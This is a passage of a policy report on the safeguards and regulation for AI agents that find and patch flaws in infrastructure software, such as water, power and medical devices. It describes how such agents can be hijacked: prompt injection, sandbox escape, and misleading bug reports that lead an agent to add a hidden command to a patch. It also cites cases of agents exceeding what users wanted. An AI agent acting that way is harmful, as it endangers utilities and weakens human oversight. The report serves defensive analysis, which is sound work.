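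The guidance only partly fits patching agents. It is mainly for training and evaluation, though it states that it may also apply to companies that deploy agents. It defines a control incident as an agent acting without instruction, and it counts an action caused by prompt injection as instructed. A hijacked patching agent therefore falls outside the definition, even though the same network limits would restrict it. ASD's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November, adds short-lived credentials and emergency shutdowns that staff have tested, but it does not cover production environments.

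Experts disagree about how far sandboxes can be trusted. Those interviewed in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) think established security controls can largely contain AI agents. *Forget the sandbox* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the security industry is looking for additional protection because agents are getting better at evading restrictions. The AI Now Institute points to recently disclosed flaws in Claude Code's sandbox.

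A supplier can limit the damage from a sandbox escape by ensuring that the computer hosting the sandbox also has no credentials and no link to the build server. An attacker who escapes then gains only that computer, which the supplier can erase.

### Read-only access and separate identities

An agent with read-only access to a repository cannot change the product. This removes the most direct route from a hijacked scan to a harmful update, and little is lost if engineers write the repairs themselves. But read-only access only prevents changes to the repository. The attacker who compromised the Trivy scanner stole credentials because the scanner ran in an environment that held them. A read-only agent can also leak the source code or leave a flaw out of its report.

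A supplier that wants the agent to write patches can give each job its own account. The finding agent reads the code and records flaws. The patching agent receives one flaw and a working copy of one product, and may only open a pull request. The release account belongs to the build system, and no agent can use it. With these separate accounts, an attacker who hijacks the finding agent cannot edit the code, and one who steals the patching agent's token can only propose a change.

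This means more accounts to manage, and the agents must pass work to each other. Free text could carry an attacker's instructions from one agent to the next, so the supplier should make the handover as plain as possible, for example by passing only the input that crashes the program and the line where it crashes.

Most of the evidence for separate identities comes from systems that lacked them. At Aqua, many automated jobs shared the token that the attacker stole. In IBM's first test, one bug report gave the researchers access to unrelated repositories. Nobody seems to have measured how much damage separate identities prevent when an attacker hijacks a patching agent.

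### Tests, signed builds and staged release

Independent tests, which the agent can neither write nor change, are meant to catch patches that are wrong or that an attacker has corrupted. In Shen, Zhang and Wang's count of results from 39 coding agents on a widely used benchmark, a stronger set of tests rejected 2,682 (18.6 percent) of the 14,446 patches that had passed the original tests. Good tests take time and, for control software, require matching equipment.

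A second AI model can review patches cheaply, but it misses many of the wrong ones. Shen, Zhang and Wang gave three Claude models 90 patches for Django, a tool for building websites. All had passed the benchmark's tests, but a stronger test showed that 55 were wrong. Opus 5.5 at a high effort setting did best but still accepted 45 percent of the wrong patches. Haiku 5.5 at low effort accepted 78 percent. The models seldom rejected correct patches, doing so in 27 of 315 reviews. Some of the errors may be excusable, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches the original bug report may not have required what the stronger test checked.

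Signing a build protects it between the supplier and the customer at little cost, but does not help if the harmful code was there before the supplier signed it. Reproducible builds offer some protection in that case. The supplier builds the same source code on two separate machines and compares the finished files. At SolarWinds, a clean second system would have produced a different program from the compromised one. Some older compilers can make the comparison difficult because they insert the time or other details that change with every build.

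Staged release limits how many sites a bad update can reach. The supplier sends the update to a few customers, waits, and then sends it to more. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty file to 1 percent of the affected computers and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Staged release also delays good updates, so the last customers to receive them keep the flaw for longer.

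Each site also needs a way to restore the old software, and staff who have practised doing it. Neither trials at a single site nor the ability to restore old software works well against a weakness that causes no trouble until an attacker uses it. For example, a two-week trial of the compromised SolarWinds update at one site would probably have shown no problems.

### What human approval is worth

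A person can approve each command before the agent runs it, or review the finished patch before anyone merges it. Most of the discouraging figures on human approval are about commands. Anthropic's account of how it built automatic approval mode reports that users accept 93 percent of permission requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 percent.

Neither number shows carelessness, because most of the requests may be harmless. Suppose an agent asks permission to run 1,000 commands, ten of which are dangerous. A reviewer who rejects only those ten still approves 99 percent of the requests, just one percentage point less than someone who approves everything without reading.

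In the Anthropic study that slipped dangerous commands into people's sessions, testers stopped about 17 percent of these commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The classifier stopped far more. The testers had less reason to care because they were not working on their own code, and Anthropic published the results to support its switch to automatic approval.

The same experiment suggests that adding human review to the classifier may stop few additional dangerous commands. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those. The testers would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's. Using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. When Anthropic tested an earlier version of the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone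 beyond what its user wanted, the classifier missed 17 percent. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

People may pay more attention to bigger decisions. According to Anthropic, users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, but only 3 percent of individual requests. A plan also contains more to object to, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, it is another reason to have engineers approve finished patches rather than individual commands.

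People who review a finished patch can also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and overlook evidence against it. The AI Now Institute cites a 2011 systematic review of this bias, by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt in a medical informatics journal, as a reason to doubt that human oversight would stop attacks like Friendly Fire. The review is much older than coding agents, but newer experiments also find a strong effect.

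*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent for very experienced radiologists and from 79.7 to 19.8 percent for inexperienced ones. A software engineer is in a better position than these radiologists because they can run the patch and see what happens.

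*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that people are least likely to catch errors when the system is usually reliable, when they are multitasking and when they are near the end of a shift. Reviewers could therefore become less likely to catch a bad patch as patching agents improve, because someone who has seen 300 good patches in a row may not read the next one closely.

*Check the box!*, a study of automation bias in hiring, summarises flight-simulator research in which people made fewer automation-bias errors when they were responsible for accuracy, or when someone had warned them about the bias and encouraged them to check the system. Adding a second crew member did not help. A supplier should therefore not assume that having two people approve a patch is twice as good as having one.

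In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) analysed responses from 79 students and 14 professionals, who each chose between two AI-written patches for four real flaws. Participants preferred patches that they understood and that seemed to preserve the program's functions. Security came up in 49 percent of the students' explanations and 27 percent of the professionals', who cared more about good coding practice. The researchers suggest that the professionals may have taken security for granted because they knew all the patches had passed tests.

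Every patch in that experiment worked, so it didn't measure how often reviewers catch a bad one. But the results suggest that an attacker would try to give a corrupted patch tidy code, a clear explanation and passing tests, because reviewers like those qualities. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) also notes that maintainers often judge AI contributions by their testing and code quality.

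A supplier could test its reviewers by occasionally adding a patch with a known weakness to the queue and removing it before release. It could also have them read each code change before the agent's explanation.

### A design for a regional utility

Suppose a regional water utility has 40 pumping stations, all running the program with the missing length check. The supplier uses agents to find flaws and propose patches. The agents cannot release the patches, and they never connect to the utility's control network.

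| Step | Who acts | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | The supplier's finding agent | Disposable sandbox, no secrets, one gateway to the model |
| Write the patch | A patching agent with its own account | A copy of one product; can only open a pull request |
| Test it | A test system with a spare controller | No agent can change the tests |
| Approve it | One named engineer | Answers for the decision and has time to make it |
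| Build and sign it | Two separate build machines | No agent has an account on either |
| Install it | The utility's own staff | One station first, then the other 39; old version kept |

Suppose an attacker has poisoned an open-source library that the supplier uses. The finding agent reads the library and runs the attacker's program. The attacker now controls a sandbox that contains a copy of the source code, but has no password to steal and no route to the utility. The supplier erases the sandbox when the scan ends.

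A more patient attacker sends the supplier a misleading bug report, and the patching agent adds a hidden command to its repair. The tests don't trigger the command, and the engineer misses it. The utility's staff install the update at one station, see it work normally for two weeks, and then install it at the others. The harmful code reaches all 40 stations even though every limit on the agent holds. To use it, the attacker has to send the right message, but the utility's firewall accepts messages only from its own stations, so the attacker also has to break into the utility.

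Several risks remain:

- The tests and the engineer may miss the same bad patches. If each catches half of 100 corrupted patches, 25 get through when their mistakes are independent, but 50 do when both catch the same ones.
- The agent may overlook a flaw, or an attacker may persuade it to, and the supplier may wrongly believe that the code is safe.
- The company that runs the model receives parts of the source code and the findings, so a break-in there could expose both.
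- An attacker may escape the sandbox and find that the supplier's network is less well separated than its diagrams show.
- Staff may loosen the limits to save time. In Anthropic's data, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks.
- The flaw stays open until the utility installs the patch.

For this design, the utility needs a test controller or access to the supplier's, an employee who can restore the old version, and several weeks to work through its stations. A small utility might share the equipment and staff with neighbouring utilities.

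### Do the limits remove the benefit?

Having a person approve every command defeats the purpose of automation, as AI Now says, but the utility design doesn't require it. Inside the sandbox, the agents can run any command without approval, so they can still build the program, crash it and test a repair. They don't have open internet access and can't release patches, but they rarely need to do either to find a flaw.

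Checking the agent's patches still takes an engineer's time. Suppose an engineer needs three days to diagnose and repair a flaw by hand, and half a day to check an agent's patch properly. Repairing twenty flaws by hand takes 60 days. If 40 percent of the agent's patches are bad, close to the best agent's failure rate in PatchBench, the engineer spends ten days checking all 20 and another 24 days repairing the eight flaws with bad patches by hand. The total is 34 days, a saving of 43 percent. At that failure rate, the agent saves time as long as a proper check takes less than 1.8 days per patch.

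These numbers are invented, apart from the failure rate, and they assume that the engineer spots every bad patch. The test equipment costs money too. Even so, the benefit outweighs the burden of the limits by a wide margin, and Dragos found and fixed real flaws under similar limits. AI Now is right in its broader claim that organisations which limit their agents will "struggle to fully resolve" the problem, as the hidden command in the utility's update shows.

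Its objection is strongest where nobody has time to check the agent's work. ASD writes that defenders' advantage depends on having enough capacity to verify and repair what the tools find. An equipment maker with a team of engineers may have that capacity, but a volunteer who maintains an open-source library alone may not. If a sandboxed agent proposes 50 patches a week, it mostly adds to that volunteer's backlog of patches to review.

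## Who assesses these tools, and which rules bind them?

No US, EU or UK rule appears to require an independent test of a patching agent before a supplier or utility uses it. Most rules for infrastructure bind the company that runs the equipment or sells the product, and they cover the changes that company makes rather than the tool that wrote them. In most sectors, a supplier could therefore legally save money by dropping the sandbox or the separate accounts from the regional utility's design.

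### What the US order requires

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is the main US policy on AI tools for defending infrastructure. President Trump signed it on 2 June 2026. It gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance to speed up the defence of civilian federal systems, expand programmes that improve AI-enabled defensive tools, and help others get access to such tools. For rural hospitals and local utilities, that access can include the most capable models "where appropriate".

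The directives bind only federal agencies. CISA issued one within days, with patch deadlines as short as three days for the most dangerous flaws, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). A power company does not have to meet those deadlines, and often couldn't if its next scheduled outage is months away. The order offers hospitals and utilities help, but it provides no money of its own and creates no rights enforceable in court. It also does not direct any agency to check that a defensive tool is secure before helping a utility get it.

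Section 3 of the order sets up tests of how good AI models are at hacking. Agencies must design a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Agencies may share the results with developers and researchers, but the order doesn't mention sharing them with the utilities that might use the model.

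Section 3 also states that nothing in it authorises a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing an AI model. The law firm K&L Gates calls this a prohibition in *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), which is slightly too strong, because the clause limits only what agencies can do under section 3 and concerns models. An energy or health regulator could still use its existing powers to set conditions for patching agents.

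The government can also intervene without a licensing system. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that in June the administration made Anthropic take its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos models offline over security worries, then relaxed the order weeks later. A supplier whose agent depended on one of those models could have lost access to the model for weeks, even without a security breach.

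### How Gold Eagle handles a flaw

The order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws. The White House launched it on 14 July as Gold Eagle. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) describes three groups of participants. AI companies, or firms using their models, look for flaws, software companies write the patches, and infrastructure operators install them.

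Suppose an AI company finds the missing length check in the pumping-station program and reports it to Gold Eagle. The clearinghouse verifies the flaw, merges the report with any duplicates and ranks it against other flaws. If the flaw is important enough, the report goes to VINCE, a platform that Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center has used since 2020 to coordinate disclosure. The center contacts the supplier, which writes a patch. K&L Gates describes Gold Eagle as a separate platform that sends reports to VINCE, while GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* describes it as working within VINCE.

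The utility might then hear about the patch from WaterISAC, the water industry's information-sharing body. WaterISAC says in *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* that it takes part in Gold Eagle and will pass relevant information to water utilities, which can also apply to join directly.

The Treasury Department houses Gold Eagle, with support from CISA, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. At launch, the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

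Gold Eagle cannot make anyone report a flaw, write a patch or install one. Mayer Brown notes that the launch announcement did not specify whether participants would commit to any of these steps. The supplier of the pumping-station program could receive the report and do nothing. CISA, the NSA and foreign partners issued non-binding guidance the day after the announcement. Inside Privacy reports that it encourages software makers to set up a clear process for receiving reports of flaws and repairing them.

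### Protecting the list of unpatched flaws

Gold Eagle's records could show an attacker which important programs are still vulnerable. The Record reports that Gold Eagle was already collecting flaws at launch, while its administrators were still creating a system to distribute them without leaks. The launch announcement did not specify how long participants would keep a flaw secret or whether a supplier could warn its customers in the meantime.

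K&L Gates sees an advantage in using Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which houses the CERT Coordination Center. As a federally funded research centre, the institute must avoid conflicts of interest and generally cannot compete with private companies. These restrictions should reassure a supplier that worries about a rival seeing the flaws in its products, but they don't prevent hackers from getting the same information.

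Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards on disclosing and handling software flaws, told Cybersecurity Dive that a central collection of unpatched flaws is "a juicy target for adversaries". In *Gold Eagle*, an article for her company, Luta Security, she points out that keys to CISA's cloud accounts sat in a public GitHub repository for six months. That incident did not involve the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, but it is a reason to ask for details about the clearinghouse's security.

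Companies also worry about the legal consequences of reporting a flaw. When they share threat information with the government, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects them from some lawsuits, antitrust claims and public-records requests. The law firm K&L Gates warns that a report sent through a university's platform may not meet the conditions for this protection. The act has lapsed twice since October 2025 and will expire again on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it.

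A senior official told reporters at the launch that without the act "this effort is fundamentally challenged". *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections to 2035. The effect of another lapse is uncertain. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an industry group, has not seen much change in sharing without a long-term extension. But according to Bureaucracy Times, experts told GAO that uncertainty about liability is a major reason companies are reluctant to share information about AI tools. Such information would include a supplier's discovery that a patching agent had been hijacked.

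### Supporters, critics and CISA's smaller role

Supporters think Gold Eagle could help most by telling people about patches. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that explaining a flaw and what to do about it is an important role for government. Officials may know which industries hostile states and criminals are targeting, so they could help a utility decide what to patch first or how to protect a controller it can't patch. Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, expects the most benefit for small operators that lack the resources to find flaws themselves.

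Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security firm Corridor, sees no need for a new clearinghouse. He thinks the private sector is doing well and that the government should rebuild CISA, the agency Congress gave this job. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and Chainguard have each launched projects that overlap with Gold Eagle. Moussouris adds that the clearinghouse can prevent duplicate scanning only among its participants, and that no central ranking of flaws will always suit a hospital, a bank and a federal agency alike.

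She also warns that the CERT Coordination Center can't afford enough analysts. If Anthropic submitted all 37,966 suspected flaws on its dashboard, ten analysts each checking five per working day would need about three years. AI can do some of this work, and Lorenc considers the concern about validation a bit outdated because companies have become better at using models to sort real flaws from false ones.

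There is little public evidence of Gold Eagle's results. In its announcement, the White House (2026) promised patching "at a speed and scale never seen before" but gave no count of flaws repaired. Moussouris urged the government to record repair times and recurring bugs before the programme grew, because otherwise nobody would know whether it had helped.

CISA says it helps run Gold Eagle, but McKay (2026) reports in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* that the agency has lost roughly a third of its workforce and scaled back its help to infrastructure operators. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that the White House's latest budget proposal would cut another $700 million. In June CISA's acting director insisted that the agency was ready to play a leading role in carrying out the order, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

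In October, Trump announced an AI task force, which he called the "Super Intelligence Force", to coordinate the government's work with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA had no visible role in the project. In November, CISA was still missing from public discussions of the task force, and experts warned that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*).

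On 12 November the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Such reports would not necessarily cover failures of AI tools used for defence. *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) reports that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross urged chief executives in September to monitor AI agents in critical infrastructure. This advice is more relevant to defensive tools, but it is not binding.

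### Do US sector rules reach a patching agent?

The power grid has some of the strictest US cyber security rules. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, can impose fines of more than $1 million per violation per day. Its standards require grid companies to check for security patches for covered systems at least every 35 days. Within another 35 days, they must install each relevant patch or have a plan to reduce the risk without it. They must also authorise changes and check where new software came from and whether anyone has altered it. At the most important control centres, they must also test changes in advance.

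These duties fall on the grid company, not on the maker of its relays or control-room software. The maker can use any agent to write patches. An update containing a hidden command could pass the check on its origin because the real supplier signed it. If the grid company used an agent inside its own network, NERC's access rules would apply, but some of them, such as those on background checks and training, are written for human users. Most local distribution networks are outside these standards.

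Rules for medical devices come closer to covering the agent itself. Since 2023, US law has required makers of new connected devices to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for finding and repairing flaws, and to supply patches. FDA quality rules also require device makers to validate the software they use in their quality systems, which plausibly includes an agent that writes or tests patches for an infusion pump. But the device maker does the validation itself, and no FDA rule sets a standard for how well an agent must resist hijacking. Device makers can usually release a patch that only improves security without advance FDA review.

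The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has issued security directives for important pipelines and railways since 2021. Operators must separate IT from OT, control access, install patches according to risk, and report cyber incidents to CISA within 24 hours. The TSA approves each operator's plan, so it could ask how an AI agent fits into it, but the directives don't specify a test for such agents.

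Water utilities have far fewer rules to follow. A 2018 law requires those serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including cyber risks, and review the assessment every five years. There has been no comparable federal standard for patching since the Environmental Protection Agency withdrew its policy on basic security measures. A regional utility with 40 pumping stations could probably let an agent update all of them in one night without breaking a federal cybersecurity rule.

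Makers of industrial equipment often follow IEC 62443, an international family of standards for control system security. The part on product development requires suppliers to protect their development environment and signing keys, use security testers who are independent of the developers, and check that each update fixes the flaw without causing new problems. These requirements are similar to the limits in the regional utility's design. But IEC 62443 is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, and its development rules date from 2018, before suppliers had AI agents. An auditor would have to decide whether a second AI model counts as an independent tester.

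The US also has no general rule on reporting incidents yet. In 2022 Congress told CISA to write one for critical infrastructure, requiring companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline, and the White House has been reviewing the rule since 1 October 2026, Bureaucracy Times reports. Gold Eagle doesn't fill the gap, because companies must still report active incidents through the existing channels, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley Rein.

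### European rules for products, operators and AI

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required companies that sell software and connected devices to report flaws that attackers are exploiting and severe security incidents. They must send a first warning within 24 hours and more detail within 72 hours. An incident can count as severe if it could put malicious code into a product or a customer's systems. If an attacker hijacked the pumping-station supplier's agent and used it to get malicious code into the release process, the supplier would probably have to report this even if no customer had installed the update.

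The main duties of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must then fix flaws throughout a product's support period, normally at least five years, and supply free security updates without delay. They are responsible for a patch whether a person or an AI agent wrote it. The act could also cover a patching agent that a company sells as software to install. In most cases, the company could assess its own agent without an outside examiner. The act may not cover an agent that runs entirely as an online service. Medical devices have separate EU rules.

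The NIS2 directive covers operators. National laws based on it apply mainly to medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and water. These organisations must manage risks from suppliers, handle software flaws securely and give a first warning of significant incidents within 24 hours. Senior managers must approve the security measures and may be liable for failures. NIS2 has no specific rule for agents, so a regulator would have to rely on these general duties. A hospital that gave an agent wide access without assessing the risks could be breaking them.

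The AI Act could in principle cover agents more directly. It classes an AI system as high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Makers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, keep records, allow human oversight, and make the systems accurate and secure. The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as infrastructure, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

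A patching tool usually won't count as a safety component, which the act defines as a component that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. A bad patch could endanger people, but under the act's preamble, components meant "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not qualify, while a system that monitors water pressure may. Courts use the preamble to interpret the act, but it is not binding.

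An agent that only looks for and repairs security flaws at a supplier is therefore probably outside the high-risk rules. The rules might apply to an agent that also changes the logic that shuts down a pump when the pressure is too high, because its purpose would no longer be only cyber security. Even then, the act would generally let the agent's maker do the required assessment itself.

Since August 2025, the AI Act has also required companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The evaluation could include testing whether a model helps attackers, but a supplier can't learn from it whether the agent it has built on the model can safely read an unfamiliar library.

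In the UK, the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 require operators of essential services in energy, transport, health and drinking water to take proportionate security measures and report significant incidents within 72 hours. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would extend these regulations to larger companies that manage other organisations' IT systems, let regulators designate critical suppliers, and require a first warning of an incident within 24 hours. The bill might cover a company that ran patching agents inside many utilities' networks, but it set no specific test for the agents.

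### Who has to do what?

In the table, "absent" means that no rule deals specifically with the matter. General contract and negligence law may still apply.

| Sector or place | Test the agent | Approve the patch | Report an incident | Bear liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US power grid | Absent | Binding: the grid company | Binding: the grid company, within one hour of identifying a reportable incident | Binding: fines for the grid company; absent for the agent's maker |
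| US medical devices | Probably binding: the device maker | Binding: the device maker | Binding: the device maker, for serious harm and some malfunctions | Binding: the device maker; absent for the agent's maker |
| US pipelines and railways under TSA directives | Absent | Binding: the operator, under its approved plan | Binding: the operator, within 24 hours | Binding: fines for the operator; absent for the agent's maker |
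| US water | Absent | Absent | Absent until CISA's national rule takes effect | Absent |
| Industrial suppliers using IEC 62443 | Absent | Voluntary: the supplier | Voluntary: the supplier informs customers of flaws | Absent |
| EU | Binding from December 2027 for some installed tools: the agent's maker | Binding from December 2027: the product's maker | Binding: the product's maker and the operator, first warning within 24 hours | Binding: fines for both; the product's maker also pays for some harm to individuals |
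| UK | Absent | Absent | Binding: the operator, within 72 hours | Binding: fines for the operator; absent for the agent's maker |

Fines do not compensate a utility for its losses, and contracts may cover only a small part of them. Suppose an AI-written patch stops a regional utility's pumps and costs it $3 million. Its contract with the supplier caps damages at $400,000, and the supplier's contract with the AI company caps them at $50,000. If both companies pay up to their caps, the utility bears $2.6 million of the loss, the supplier $350,000 and the AI company $50,000. These figures are invented, but such caps are common in software contracts. A court might also have to decide whether the agent was defective or the supplier should have caught the bad patch.

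The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. Someone injured by a defective program could claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. The directive would not cover a utility's business losses. Claiming against the AI company could also be difficult, because its agent helped write the program but isn't part of it.

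Moussouris recommends that governments consider liability laws for commercial software makers and help pay for open-source maintenance. She argues that voluntary investment has not been enough. Stronger liability would give suppliers a reason to test their agents, though it might also discourage them from using agents that could find flaws their engineers would miss.

### What anyone has tested

A utility can learn more from government tests about attackers than about the tools it might buy. The UK's simulated networks and the planned US benchmark both measure a model's hacking skill. A model that does well in such tests can still be vulnerable to an attack like Friendly Fire, and its skill makes a hijacking more dangerous.

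Tests of the defensive tools themselves have come mainly from companies and independent researchers. They cover different parts of the problem.

| Who tested | The model's hacking skill | The tool's own security | The quality of its patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Tests before or during release | Anthropic's tests of automatic approval mode, including one by outside evaluators | Checks inside products; counts of accepted patches |
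| Governments | The UK's simulated networks; the planned US benchmark | No published test of a commercial patching agent found | DARPA's contest for experimental systems |
| Independent researchers and other companies | Frenos's planning test; Forescout's attack on a PLC | Friendly Fire; Rehberger's attack; IBM's tests of two products | PatchBench and the studies of misleading bug reports |

None of these is a published test of a patching agent in a working power station, hospital, railway or water plant. Dragos's scan of its own products came fairly close, but the company reported on its own work and did not let the agents patch customers' equipment.

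US agencies are still working out how to assess AI in infrastructure generally. GAO recommended better guidance for the agencies that assess AI risks in each sector, and in February 2026 the department responsible expected to finish the work by 31 March 2027. NIST began an initiative on standards for AI agents the same month, but they are still in development, according to Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026).

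A useful test would have to include attackers who can change their methods after each failure. By the 3/*n* rule of thumb, about 300 independent attacks would all have to fail before a supplier could be fairly confident that fewer than 1 percent succeed. A separate test would have to measure whether the agent's patches close flaws without disrupting the equipment.

The results could also go out of date quickly. For example, if the full test takes six weeks and the AI company replaces the model every 12 weeks, a supplier that waits for the test can use each model for only six weeks before the next one arrives. The supplier could keep using the older model if the AI company allows it, but would miss improvements, perhaps including better resistance to hijacking. A shorter test after each change would help, as long as the supplier repeated the full test when the agent gained new tools or access.

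Contracts could require such tests before any law does. Crowell & Moring reports that the US Defense Department plans mandatory security requirements for the AI it buys. A proposed clause for other federal contracts would make AI suppliers keep logs for at least 90 days after a security incident involving government data. A small water utility has little power to demand similar terms alone, but a group of utilities that buy the same pumping-station program could ask their supplier for test results, notice of model changes and a higher limit on damages.
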